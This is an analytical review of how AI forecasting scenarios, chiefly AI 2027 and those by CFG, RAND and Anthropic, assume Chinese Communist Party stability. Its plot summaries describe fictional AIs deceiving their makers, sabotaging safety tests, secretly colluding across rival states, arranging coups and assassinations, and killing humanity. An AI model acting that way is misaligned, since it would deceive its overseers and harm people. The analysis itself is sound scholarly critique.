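# Assumptions about Chinese Communist Party stability in AI scenarios

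## China's party-state and the assumption that it will last

The Chinese Communist Party has governed China since 1949. The country is a party-state, which means party bodies direct the government, the army and the courts, and whoever leads the party leads the country. Xi Jinping has led the party since 2012.

China also appears regularly in the scenarios that researchers and think tanks write about advanced AI, usually as the rival of the United States in a race to build the most capable systems, or as its partner in a treaty to slow the race. It usually has a single leadership with one set of aims throughout. In *AI 2027*, probably the best known of these scenarios, the Communist Party loses power, but only because its own AI turns on it. More ordinary things could go wrong first. Xi Jinping, who was 72 in April 2026, could die or fall ill, setting off a struggle over who rules next. Members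 of the elite could turn on each other, or slow growth could lead to protests. The party's relationship with the companies that build China's AI could also improve or worsen.

### How scenario writers choose what varies

A scenario set is two or more stories of the future, published together, that differ on chosen uncertainties, called axes. The simplest sets have two axes with two values each, which gives four stories. Stories also contain branches. A branch is a point where events could go another way, together with the story that follows if they do.

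The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, has described how it chose the axes for *Advanced AI: Possible Futures*, a set of scenarios it worked on from August 2024 to April 2025. The team started with 25 candidate factors by its own count, though its published lists contain 22. A factor qualified if a change in it would alter a high-stakes decision, for example by redirecting billions in AI investment. The team then kept nine that it judged to be as independent of one another as possible. It dropped factors that were too far "upstream", which mattered mainly through their effect on something else, and factors that were too far "downstream", which were mostly consequences. The nine include whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster and whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one.

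The team treated each of the nine as a yes-or-no question, which gives 2⁹, or 512, possible worlds. It removed combinations that it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, such as an arms race in a world where AI cannot automate AI research. It grouped the rest into about ten stories, partly to avoid overwhelming readers.

Several of the 22 published factors involve China, which appears as the developer close behind, a government running a project worth more than $10 billion, a signatory to a safety agreement, and the power that blockades or invades Taiwan. None of the 22 concerns who leads China or whether the party still governs it. The list does include the 2024 American presidential election, but CFG left it out of the final nine as an upstream factor. CFG would probably have left out a change of leader in Beijing too, had anybody proposed it, since it would also affect AI indirectly,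 through export controls, rivalry and the chances of a treaty.

No set of scenarios can vary every factor, because each extra yes-or-no axis doubles the number of worlds. A tenth axis would have given CFG 1,024 of them. But the stories still have to include some version of China, and unless a writer decides otherwise, it will be today's. Every story in the set can therefore depend on Xi being in office in 2032, even if no one on the team believes he will be. A reader who sees ten different futures may think they cover a wide range of possibilities, but they all share this assumption, and an error in it would affect every one.

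Neil Thomas and Lobsang Tsering state the premise openly in an outlook for Chinese politics in 2026 that they wrote for the Asia Society, an American institution with a research centre on China. They consider continuity the most likely case, but say it holds only if Xi stays healthy, competition with the United States stays bounded and local government finances do not collapse. They also describe another scenario to show what the forecast "assumes away". Their outlook covers one year. AI scenarios that run into the 2030s need the same conditions to hold for several times as long, and rarely list them.

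### The institutions

The party has 100.3 million members, about 7 percent of China's population, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026). The Central Committee, at the top of the party, has about 200 full and 170 alternate members. About two dozen of the full members form the Politburo, the party's leading group. Seven of those, led by the general secretary, Xi, form the Politburo Standing Committee, which makes the main decisions. Xi is also China's president, but that post carries few powers.

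The party and the government have parallel organizations down to the level of small towns, and at each level the party official outranks the government one. A provincial party secretary, for example, outranks the governor. The members of the Standing Committee also hold the top posts in the rest of the system. The second-ranked member is premier and runs the government, and the third heads the legislature. A separate party commission oversees the supreme court, the prosecutors, the police and the ministry of state security.

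The armed forces, too, formally serve the party rather than the country, and they take orders from the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. The commission had seven members after the last reshuffle in 2022. By the end of October 2026, purges had reduced it to Xi and one vice-chair, Zhang Shengmin, whose background is in enforcing discipline, as reported in *China's Communist Party conclave on toughening discipline sees record expulsions, absences* (2026).

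The party's constitution sets a five-year cycle for choosing its leaders (official English text in China Daily, 2023). A national congress elects the Central Committee, which then elects the Politburo, its Standing Committee and the general secretary, and decides who sits on the Central Military Commission. The general secretary must already belong to the Standing Committee. The Central Committee meets in full session, called a plenum, at least once a year, and the Politburo and its Standing Committee exercise its powers between plenums. A congress may be held early if the Central Committee thinks it necessary or if more than a third of the provincial party organisations ask for one, but it may be delayed only in "unusual circumstances". The next congress is due in the second half of 2027.

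On paper, then, the leader answers to the committee. The same constitution bans personality cults, forbids any leader to decide major issues alone and states that no official holds a post for life. But it also obliges every party member to uphold Xi's "core position", and this obligation seems to count for more in practice. Xi broke with recent custom by taking a third term as general secretary in 2022. At the plenum of October 2026 he presented the report on the Politburo's work himself, and the Central Committee "fully affirmed" that work, according to Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026). The formal rules could still matter a good deal once the leader is gone, because they identify who chooses a successor.

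The party is also present inside companies. Article 18 of the *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) provides for a party organisation in companies and requires the company to give it the conditions it needs to work. The party constitution sets the threshold at three party members. The organisation's role depends on who owns the firm. In a state-owned enterprise, according to China Daily's text, the party committee plays a "leadership role" and decides major issues. In a private firm, the organisation is meant to carry out party policy, see that the firm obeys the law, lead the trade union and promote the firm's healthy development. These tasks do not give the party cell of a private AI developer a formal vote on what the company trains or releases. Having a party organisation inside such a company does not by itself give the party control, though the party has other ways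 of getting what it wants.

### Four claims inside "stability"

People who call China stable usually mean several things at once. At least four claims hide in the word, and each can fail without the others:

- The leader stays. This fails if Xi dies, becomes too ill to govern, retires or loses a struggle for power.
- The elite holds together. This fails if the few hundred people in the top bodies, or the generals, split into camps that work against one another or against the leader.
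- The public stays quiet. This fails if protest spreads beyond the scattered local cases that the police can contain.
- The party rules. This fails only with regime change, the end of Communist Party rule, as distinct from a change of leader within it.

In the least likely of the three scenarios in Thomas and Tsering's outlook, a shock such as a sudden health problem for Xi upends Chinese politics. They expect that it could cause a crisis of confidence, speed up the jockeying over the succession or push policy towards emergency mobilisation. If Xi could not return to work, the first claim would fail, and the second would be under strain because several members of the Standing Committee may want the job. But mass protests need not follow, and the party has its own procedure for replacing him. The Politburo calls a plenum, and the Central Committee elects one of the remaining members of the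 Standing Committee. China would then have a new leader and possibly a new policy on AI, but the party would have stayed in power throughout.

The third claim can fail in a similar way. Thomas and Tsering think the system will hold if protests by homebuyers or the unemployed stay isolated, but that Xi may feel compelled to tighten control further if the protests spread. They do not foresee the party's fall in either case.

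A secure leader does not guarantee a united elite either. Only 279 of the 376 people the congress had named to the Central Committee four years earlier attended the October 2026 plenum. This was the highest rate of absence since Mao's time, and purges accounted for many of the empty seats. Observers still expected Xi to take another term. There is dispute over whether purges on this scale are a sign of a divided elite or of a leader strong enough to remove anyone he likes. Either way, the claim that the leader is secure and the claim that the elite is united need separate evidence.

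The four claims need different evidence. The long survival of one-party regimes is relevant to the fourth claim but has almost no bearing on the first, since a party can outlive many leaders. A scenario that needs all four to hold for its whole length also rests on a riskier assumption than it appears to, because the four together can be no more probable than the least probable of them. The claims are not independent, since a leader's death can split an elite, and a split elite may hesitate to send in the police.

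### China as a single player

AI scenarios mostly use phrases like "China decides" or "Beijing responds", as though a country were a person. Political scientists call a state treated this way a unitary actor. The best-known account of the habit is Graham Allison's *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968), which examined explanations of the October 1962 crisis over Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Allison found that most analysts explained such events by identifying the nation's goal and showing how the action served it. He called this the rational policy model, or Model I; later writers mostly call it the "rational actor" model. In it, the nation has one set of goals, one list of options and one estimate of each option's consequences, and it picks the option whose consequences it values most. Analysts also use the model to work backwards from an action to the goal it must have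 served.

Treating a nation as a single decision-maker turns the actions of thousands of officials into something a reader can follow. It also lets an analyst make predictions without inside knowledge, by working out the nation's best move. Much of the theory of nuclear deterrence rests on the inference that a nation becomes less likely to choose an option as the consequences for it get worse. The approach is attractive to people writing about China because its government is so closed.

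Allison argues that treating a government as a single actor hides the fact that its policy comes from a conglomerate of large organisations and political players. He compares foreign policy to a chess game that an observer follows on a screen, seeing only the moves. The pieces might belong to separate organisations that each move their own by routine (his Model II), or to several players with different aims who bargain over every move (his Model III), though the observer would naturally guess that one player is trying to win.

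If China signed a limit on the size of AI training runs and a Chinese company exceeded it six months later, a reader using Model I would conclude that Beijing had decided to cheat. Under Model II, the ministry that licenses data centres may have kept using its old procedure. Under Model III, opponents of the deal may have regained influence in the Politburo. Sanctions might be a sensible response in the first case but a poor one in the other two.

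*Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond, 1992) acknowledged the enormous influence of Allison's work but concluded that all three models needed substantial reformulation. *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, by the historian Barton Bernstein, argued that even the revised edition of Allison's later book failed to explain the crisis. These criticisms are good reasons not to rely on Models II and III for forecasts. Model I is still useful for describing what people assume when they write that "China decides."

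It also hides changes of leadership over time, which matter more here than the bargaining does. Allison cites Hans Morgenthau, a leading theorist of international relations, who saw it as a merit of the rational outline that a country's foreign policy appears continuous whatever the motives and qualities of its successive statesmen. In a scenario about China, that continuity is in doubt. A new leader might want something else, and a model with one fixed set of goals can't represent that change.

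Two reports suggest that "China decides" is a better approximation under Xi than it was before him. The earlier one, the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding China's Political System*, described power as "diffuse, complex, and at times highly competitive", and said top leaders could not always dictate policy. Lawrence (2021), in *China's Political System in Charts*, described a leader who had built up both the party's authority and his own, and whose 2018 reorganisation strengthened the party at the expense of the state. This concentration of power makes the approximation serviceable from month to month, but it also makes it less reliable across a succession, because the more the state's aims are one man's, the more may change when he goes.

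### What a break would change

A political upheaval in Beijing matters for AI through its effects on three things, and every branch in which one of the four claims fails has to be judged on all three.

First, upheaval could speed up or slow down Chinese AI, because progress depends on money, chips, engineers and officials willing to approve things. Thomas and Tsering describe officials who already avoid experiments for fear of a misstep, and a leadership struggle would give them more reason to be afraid. But Thomas and Tsering also mention emergency mobilisation as a possible response to a shock, which could bring AI more resources. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, which favours AI, might continue under a successor simply because it was already under way.

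Instability in the party could also leave it unclear who can order an AI model trained, deployed or switched off, and whose orders engineers would follow if they conflicted. In ordinary times, the chain of command leads up to Xi. If it broke, the army, the security ministries, rival members of the Standing Committee and the companies' own managers could all claim control, and the party constitution's modest provisions for private firms would do little to settle the matter.

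The last is China's ability to make an agreement and to keep it, and it could have one ability without the other. Making an agreement requires someone with the authority to commit the country. Under the party constitution, only the Central Committee decides major national policies, with the Politburo acting for it between plenums. A Politburo in the middle of a succession fight may have nobody who can safely be seen conceding anything to Washington. Keeping an agreement requires data centres to comply and the next leader to honour it. Thomas and Tsering give a domestic parallel, a 2025 law meant to reassure private business. Its credibility depends on whether local officials stop harassing and overtaxing firms. CFG's axis for a safety agreement records only whether at least 20 countries and regions, including China, have established a binding framework. A new leader who badly wanted calm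 abroad might sign such a framework sooner than Xi would, but be less able to enforce it at home.

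## AI 2027: the party falls when its own AI turns on it

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China, month by month towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every mental task. Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, leads the AI Futures Project, the research group to which his colleagues also belong. Rodriguez and Cox, who made a video about the scenario's sequel, say that millions of people have read *AI 2027*, including the American vice-president, JD Vance.

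The story splits in October 2027, when a US committee of company and government representatives votes on whether to keep using an AI that may be deceiving its makers. A 6–4 vote to continue leads to the "race" ending and a 6–4 vote to stop leads to the "slowdown" ending, so two members changing their votes would change the outcome.

### China wakes up

In the mid-2026 chapter, China's general secretary commits fully to an AI push he had been trying to avoid. The general secretary, whom AI 2027 does not name, has always preferred factories to software and distrusts software companies. But China has only about 12 percent of the world's AI-relevant computing power, its chips are smuggled, old, or about three years behind the best, and DeepCent trails OpenBrain by six months. He commits after hawks in the party warn him that he can no longer ignore the race.

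He starts to nationalise AI research. The companies share ideas at first. By the end of the year they also share model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, and split tasks between their data centres. Over about a year the best researchers merge into a collective led by DeepCent (in reality, several Chinese developers were still competing in the autumn of 2026). A Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant houses a huge new data centre, along with secure offices and homes for the researchers. The collective now uses almost half of China's compute, and over 80 percent of new chips go to the zone. Much of the remaining compute runs things like recommendation algorithms, and some companies don't want to hand over everything they have.

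By August 2027 the zone holds 60 percent of China's compute, and DeepCent uses another 15 percent elsewhere. China's share of the world's compute has fallen to 10 percent, while OpenBrain alone has 20 percent. (A shorter summary by the AI Futures Project puts the zone at 10 percent of the world's compute, but the figures in the full text imply about 6 percent.) In the story, China centralises its compute because one man changed his mind, and Kokotajlo and colleagues call this centralisation China's only advantage.

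### Where Chinese politics goes

After that chapter there is much less about politics in Beijing. In February 2027 the leadership orders its spies to steal the weights of OpenBrain's best model, and they succeed. In August the "doves" want to steal more weights, while the "hawks" want to move against Taiwan. The general secretary reappears in November 2027, in the race ending. He fears that the United States could soon use AI to bring about regime change in China, and Chinese researchers have frightened him with evidence that AI might escape human control. He offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause, but the American president turns him down. The slowdown ending refers to the Chinese side only as "China", "the CCP" or "Chinese leadership".

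AI 2027 gives American politics far more attention than Chinese politics. It includes a whistleblower, congressional subpoenas, a plan to replace OpenBrain's chief executive that the White House drops after staff protest, and a presidential election with primaries and polls. It never mentions the Chinese party congress due in the second half of 2027, which would fall in the months the story narrates most closely.

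In the race ending, nobody overthrows the party. The American and Chinese AIs secretly agree to support each other against the humans. In 2029 the two governments sign what they believe is a peace deal, and a joint AI called Consensus-1 replaces both systems. After that, leaders only appear to lead. The party presumably still governs in name until mid-2030, when Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

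The party takes longer to fall in the slowdown ending. By June 2028 DeepCent's newest model, DeepCent-2, is part of the Chinese military and advises the government. American diplomats warn their Chinese counterparts that the model is probably misaligned, meaning it has goals its makers did not intend, and offer to prove this if given access to its weights. Beijing suspects a trick but agrees to run tests the Americans supply. DeepCent-2 passes, possibly because it has sabotaged them.

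A month later, DeepCent-2 secretly negotiates with Safer-4, the American superintelligence. DeepCent-2 doesn't care about China and is willing to betray it. Under their deal, Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. If Safer-4 also wants to overthrow the Chinese government, DeepCent-2 will agree for "an extra few percent of resources". They hide the deal behind a public peace treaty, under which both countries replace their chips with ones that can run only a new, jointly designed AI. That AI's overriding duty is to enforce the secret deal. Safer-4 reports all this to the White House, but Beijing hears only the cover story.

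AI 2027, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes the end of Communist Party rule in four sentences. Around 2030, "surprisingly widespread" protests for democracy break out in China. The party tries to suppress them, but its own AI systems sabotage the effort, and a bloodless coup aided by drones leads to elections. The American and Chinese AIs had planned this for years.

### Regime change as a result

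The party's fall comes about two years after the AIs divide up the future, so it can't affect who wins the race or what the treaty contains. Until then the party rules a quiet public, with no sign of a new leader or a split at the top. Superintelligence then causes the protests to succeed and the party to fall more or less at once. Political upheaval in China is always a result of advanced AI in this scenario, never an earlier event that changes how AI develops.

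Yet an earlier upheaval would matter at several points in the story. If the general secretary had a stroke in the spring of 2027, companies already reluctant to give up their chips might stall until they knew who was in charge, and DeepCent would fall further behind. In the scenario, one of the main arguments for continuing to use the suspect American AI is that DeepCent is only two months behind. With a gap of six months, two members of the committee might well have voted the other way. The hawks, who already wanted action against Taiwan, could also have won the succession. And only a fairly secure leader can offer unprecedented concessions to a rival, so the November offer might never have come.

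Kokotajlo and colleagues don't explain why they leave such events out, but their method makes the omission likely. They wrote the scenario one period at a time, asking "what would happen next". A writer who picks the most plausible next step each time will leave out anything with a 5 percent chance of happening. If twenty such events are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that they are describing one of many possible futures, and they invite others to write alternative branches.

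The short timeline is a better defence, because only about two years pass between the general secretary's decision and the AIs' bargain, and most leaders survive two years. But in a November 2025 note, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. If the same events take until the 2030s, the defence weakens with each year.

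### What the coup would need

Mass protest needs people who want to protest and expect others to join them, since opponents of a government often hide their views until they see a crowd. "AI 2027" doesn't explain what leads the Chinese public to protest in 2030. Its few details about daily life suggest a contented country. The 2028 treaty gets a rapturous welcome on both sides of the Pacific, and by 2029 basic incomes and foreign aid have ended poverty even in developing countries. The AIs may have stirred up the protests themselves, though the scenario never confirms this. An American model from early 2028 could easily outdo the CIA at mass influence campaigns if it had a state's resources.

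The failure of repression has more support in the text. DeepCent-2 has been inside the military since 2028, and both countries are building robots and drones for war. In an appendix about power grabs in the United States, Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that once an AI-run army is stronger than the human one, it no longer matters what human soldiers are willing to fight for. Presumably the same is true in China. But the robot army was still much smaller than human armies in May 2028, and protesters usually meet the police before they meet the army. Nothing in the scenario makes China's police dependent on AI, so a local police chief could still try to clear a square with a few hundred officers. For the coup to be bloodless, he would have to refuse, or something would have to stop him without hurting anybody.

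Elections also need somebody to call them, candidates to stand in them, and an army and civil service that accept the result. AIs with years to prepare could perhaps arrange all of that, but "AI 2027" says only that a plan existed and doesn't describe it. No person or organisation takes over from the party, and the scenario doesn't say what happens to its 100 million members. The elections may not be free either. The secret bargain of 2028 allowed for a "US puppet state", and China ends up in a world government under American control.

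The passage gives the plotters a motive and most of the means, but it contains very little about China. AI 2027 adds that similar events happen in other countries, which suggests that almost any government would fall to the same plot. The passage is therefore weak evidence about the party's stability. It describes what a hostile superintelligence could do to a state that had armed it, with little reference to the party's ordinary weaknesses.

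### What Chinese readers saw

Most Chinese-language coverage left the coup out. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* examined nine items, mostly from the first few days after publication. The most prominent, an article on Sina Finance and The Paper, removed everything about China from its timeline. A video on the Chinese video site Bilibili covered most of the plot involving China but skipped the 2030 protests. The study suggests that writers may have censored themselves, since the original website was still accessible in China without special software.

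The Sina article seems likely to have left out the protests and the coup for political reasons. But the AI Futures Project's own English summary also omits them, though it describes the deal with China's AI. They are a small part of a long scenario, and people who shorten it may drop them for that reason alone.

### Criticism of the two-player picture

Gatlen objected on the forum LessWrong that the scenario reduces the race to OpenBrain against DeepCent. Scott Alexander, a co-author, had defended the choice of a single leading American company. He argued that most industries have a leader, and that when AI is improving AI, a lead of a few months turns into a huge gap. Gatlen replied that if small leads become huge, it is hard to explain how DeepCent, a Chinese company, stays close while Anthropic and Google DeepMind drop out of the race. The scenario's explanation is that China stole a model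 and pooled its compute. The party leadership made both decisions, so DeepCent's place in the race depends on the politics that the story mostly leaves out.

Gatlen also doubted that two rival AIs could strike a bargain. The weaker AI would struggle to check that the stronger was being honest, and merging their goals in a shared successor might be too difficult or take too long. He was writing about the "race" ending, but the doubt about honesty also applies to the coup, because DeepCent-2 agrees to it only as part of a bargain with a stronger AI. If the bargain fails, the party might still lose control of its AI, but there would be no particular reason for an elected government to replace the party.

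A review of *AI 2027* in Inference Magazine called the governments' behaviour "extremely unrealistic". It argued that great powers fear anything that might upset nuclear deterrence, that nobody in Washington would be "jubilant" about a decisive lead over China, and that both sides would want to check each other's capabilities. That may be a fair criticism of the American president in the story, but it still treats each government as a single actor, only a more careful one. On Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, many commenters complained of an anti-China bias. One of them, Zhang Shengwu, came closer to addressing political stability by arguing that geopolitical instability and human factors could disrupt the timeline.

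### The sequel

In *AI 2040*, the group's next large scenario, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) describe what they think should happen and stress that they are not predicting it. China has a different role in this scenario, in which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Under the plan, AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and the world enters what the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction", a deliberate reference to nuclear deterrence.

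Scott Alexander, who wrote some of Plan A, says in *Introducing Plan A*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that the plan depends on a joint regulatory regime with China. In the story, the United States makes only good choices, while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart it when that benefits them. Semafor's *View* column described the story as a bit like a fairy tale in which the world's leaders set politics aside.

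The change of role makes China's stability more important. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, a new leader in Beijing could not easily break the treaty, because the chips themselves would enforce it. The new plan needs governments to cooperate for about a decade. Xi would be 86 in April 2040, so the deal would very probably have to outlast him. The threat to destroy a cheater's compute might also deter a successor from cheating, as long as he controlled the data centres and the people running them.

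## Laboratory and think-tank scenarios that hold Chinese politics fixed

AI 2027 is one story by one team, but scenarios from an AI company and two think tanks, along with several games and a mathematical model, suggest that its neglect of Chinese politics isn't unusual.

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, expects transformative AI to exist by 2028. Its *2028* (2026) describes two versions of that year, which differ because of American policy. In the first, Washington has tightened its export controls on chips and stopped Chinese developers from training their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the second, Washington has done neither, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

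Anthropic thinks the two countries are competing on four fronts: building the most capable models, using them at home, supplying them to the rest of the world, and "resilience". Resilience concerns which countries "sustain political stability through the economic transition". Anthropic says it won't focus on resilience in the essay, although it expects stability to be a critical advantage for the countries that keep it.

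Leaving out the party's resilience affects the argument. In the first scenario, America's lead gives it leverage to win Beijing's cooperation on AI governance and trade. But the 2027 party congress falls between the essay's publication and the year it describes. Neither scenario allows for the possibility that a leadership paralysed by that congress falls behind even with plenty of chips, or that a new one might want a deal even if the American lead were small.

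Anthropic also treats the party and the companies as one side, describing Chinese labs as under the party's "jurisdiction and control". But its own evidence shows them disagreeing in public. Executives at leading Chinese labs complain that the chip controls hold them back, while the people who call the controls futile are mostly party officials and state media. Anthropic suspects the officials of trying to influence American policy. Anthropic itself competes with these labs and would benefit from the measures it recommends. Because its essay urges Washington to act quickly, it also has little reason to discuss at length how China might falter without American action.

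### Instability as a motive and as a result

RAND, an American research organisation, published a larger set in July 2025. In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) describe eight worlds shaped by artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. The worlds differ in whether several actors race closely to build AGI or one leads, and in whether AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives. Because the second variable is an outcome, the team could fix the end of each story and then ask what would have to be true to reach it.

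The approach draws on assumption-based planning, a RAND method for finding the assumptions that would cause a plan to fail if they proved false. Pavel and colleagues therefore discuss the key assumptions behind each world, such as whether America's allies cooperate on chip controls or whether developers can keep AGI under control. They don't list the party's continued rule of China as an assumption in any of the eight worlds.

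Domestic politics does appear in three of the worlds. In "Authoritarian Advantage", AGI makes party rule more secure. Surveillance systems identify dissidents with almost perfect accuracy, and an AI adviser gives the leader the bad news that his subordinates would hide. Civil unrest grows instead in the United States, where automation has put many people out of work. In "The AGI Coup", AI systems escape human control and could overthrow governments anywhere. Pavel and colleagues don't try to explain how, since they doubt that human models of regime change apply to AGI.

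The last world, "Mushroom Cloud Computing", comes closest to an exception. China has lost access to advanced chips, fears falling permanently behind, and may move against Taiwan. Its main worry is "economic strangulation and faltering regime control". Here weakness at home helps to cause a war, whereas in AI 2027 the AI causes the weakness. But Pavel and colleagues don't discuss the regime's control beyond that phrase, and go on to compare China's position with Japan's before Pearl Harbor. They don't say whether the party is losing control of the public, local officials or the army. This matters because a leader who feared his own generals might be more reluctant to start a war.

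CFG left China's leadership off its list of candidate factors. Its *The future of AI* has five scenarios with two endings each, and one of those ten endings includes a change of power in Beijing. In "Loss of control", set in early 2032, drones assassinate dozens of political and corporate leaders around the world within a day, and emergency elections follow. The scenario covers China in one sentence, in which the party leadership "falls to a more liberal president who immediately repurposes the surveillance state". Misaligned AI systems turn out to have arranged all of it. China's government changes only after humans have lost control of events, as with the coup in AI 2027. CFG doesn't say how a liberal became president or whether the party survives.

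American leaders change more often in this set. A newly elected or inaugurated American president appears in three of the ten endings, including one in July 2031, when no inauguration is due. The party congresses of 2027 and 2032 fall within the years the set covers, but CFG mentions neither.

In the "Arms race" scenario, whether there is a war depends on the Chinese president. By mid-2027 the party has begun to see American dominance in AI as a possible threat to its existence. A year later the president proposes a pause in military AI, and Washington refuses because it could not verify one. In the first ending he invades Taiwan, and the war spreads across the Pacific. In the second he blockades the island, and a nuclear standoff leads to a tense truce with international inspectors. CFG doesn't explain why he would choose one over the other, and no general or member of the Politburo takes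 part in the choice. A split in the leadership would be an obvious explanation, with the outcome depending on which side won.

### Who controls the companies

The scenarios differ more on the relationship between the party and China's AI companies. In "Arms race", the president orders the companies into a consortium with the government. They pool their computing power, stop publishing their model weights and plan to move researchers to a new AI zone near the Three Gorges Dam. The government also tells SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer, to prioritize AI chips over phone chips.

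In "Take-off", the state backs a company called UnboundAI instead of absorbing it. Its chief executive advises the leadership directly, and the president arranges an alliance with a larger technology firm that gives UnboundAI five times as much compute. The company keeps a good deal of freedom. In early 2029, after weeks of internal debate, it releases a family of superintelligent models and makes the weights of the two smaller ones public. CFG says the company consulted European policymakers first, but doesn't say whether the party approved the release. Later that year, terrorists use a version with its safeguards removed to plan a biological attack.

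So the party's arrangement with its companies affects who can use the most dangerous models. But the scenarios can't isolate that effect, because Washington's arrangement with its own companies changes at the same time. Both governments launch secret military projects in "Arms race", and both support private champions in "Take-off". No scenario has Beijing tightening control over its companies while Washington leaves its own alone, or the reverse.

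An earlier set of RAND scenarios varied the relationship between government and AI companies only for the United States. *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) outlined four scenarios, including one that left American AI to private companies and another in which the government took it over. China had a single arrangement, in which Huawei, Baidu and a Beijing research institute shared resources with the state and surprised the world with a breakthrough. The experts RAND consulted thought such a breakthrough very unlikely because the United States was better at empowering private innovators. If that was the reason for America's lead, the freedom of Chinese companies was an obvious thing to vary too.

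### China in games and models

A person playing China in a game can surprise the other players, but not every exercise allows for this. In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, participants advise the American president during a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario that opens with American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party "had decided" to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. The participants argued over whether the timetable was technically credible, and some favoured an understanding with China to reduce the danger to humanity. An American president would also want to know how firm the decision was, who had opposed it and whether it would survive a change of leader.

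The three RAND researchers worry about "strategic and crisis stability" between the two countries, which is what "stability" usually means in work on the AI race. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection that RAND co-commissioned, likewise links stability to international security and to the precedent of nuclear weapons. Discussions of "instability" in this literature are mostly about how wars start.

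*Intelligence Rising* has a more developed Chinese side. In this game, players act as governments and AI companies racing to build very powerful AI. An early version, described in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), gave China's government a president and a defence minister, and gave the technology company Tencent a chief executive and a head of its AI lab. In principle, players could use these four roles to act out a split within the elite or a quarrel between the state and a company.

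*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes twelve patterns that recurred in 43 games the team ran between 2020 and 2024, almost 200 hours of play. Chinese companies usually sided with China and American ones with the United States. Full nationalisation was easier in China, while partnerships between government and business were easier in the United States. Elections disrupted American strategy, whereas China was "generally more consistent and rational" in its efforts to reduce risk.

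The last finding is weak evidence about China, because the game's players and rules produced it. Designers can easily include American elections, which come on known dates, but a succession in Beijing has no fixed date or familiar procedure, and none of the twelve patterns involves one. A game without a succession will tend to make China look like the steadier partner. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also noticed that even American players found it hard to switch quickly between playing presidents of different parties, and playing rival members of the Politburo is presumably harder.

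*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) has the simplest portrayal of China. It models the race mathematically as a series of games between two players, the United States and China. The first is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both sides would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each has reason to sabotage the other regardless of what the other does. Root then adds decisive new weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of a first strike, each of which makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes more plausible only when the model also includes dangers that build up for both sides, such as misuse or loss of control.

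This model never replaces either player, and a simple example can show the effect of that assumption. In a textbook repeated game, two rivals can keep a deal if both know that cheating once will end it for good. Suppose that a year of cooperation is worth 3 to each side, a year of mutual sabotage is worth 1, and cheating a partner who keeps the deal is worth 9 in the year it happens. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from Root. A side that cheats gains an extra 6 that year and loses 2 in every later year. The deal holds if each side values next year's payoff at least (9 − 3)/(9 − 1), or 0.75, times as much as this year's.

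If both sides value continued cooperation next year at 0.8, they keep the deal. But if there is a 10 percent chance each year that a new leader in Beijing will abandon it and both sides will return to sabotage, that value falls to 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, which is below the threshold. Cheating first is then the better choice for both sides. The prospect of a succession can therefore end the agreement before the succession happens, even if the present leaders would have kept the deal for as long as they were in office.

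### The works compared

For each of these works and AI 2027, the table shows whether China's leader changes, whether the elite splits, whether public unrest spreads, and whether the party's control over AI companies changes. "Yes" means that the item differs between two stories or changes during one because of human decisions or ordinary events. "Through AI" means that it changes only because of AI systems. "Touched on" means that the work mentions the possibility or leaves room for it but doesn't show it happening. Changes that happen only in the United States don't count.

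| Work | Leader | Elite | Unrest | Control of companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | Through AI | Touched on | Through AI | Yes |
| Anthropic, two scenarios for 2028 | No | No | Touched on | No |
| Pavel and colleagues, 2023 | No | No | No | No |
| Pavel and colleagues, 2025 | Through AI | No | Touched on | No |
| CFG, five scenarios | Through AI | No | No | Yes |
| Predd and colleagues, Day After AGI | No | No | No | No |
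| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, Intelligence Rising | No | Touched on | No | Yes |
| Root, game theory | No | No | No | No |

A few of these entries are judgement calls. Anthropic's "resilience" and RAND's "faltering regime control" could each cover a split elite as well as unrest. AI 2027 has hawks and doves in Beijing, but their disagreement never becomes a struggle for power. Stricter or looser coding would move some entries between "no" and "touched on", but would not produce a "yes" in the first three columns. China's leader does not die, lose office or face a serious rival for ordinary human reasons in any of the eight works.

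The claim that AI scenarios hold the party-state constant is therefore correct for leaders, elites and the public, but it is wrong for companies in three of the eight works. The eight are prominent works, not a random sample, so the table can't be used to estimate a percentage for AI scenarios in general.

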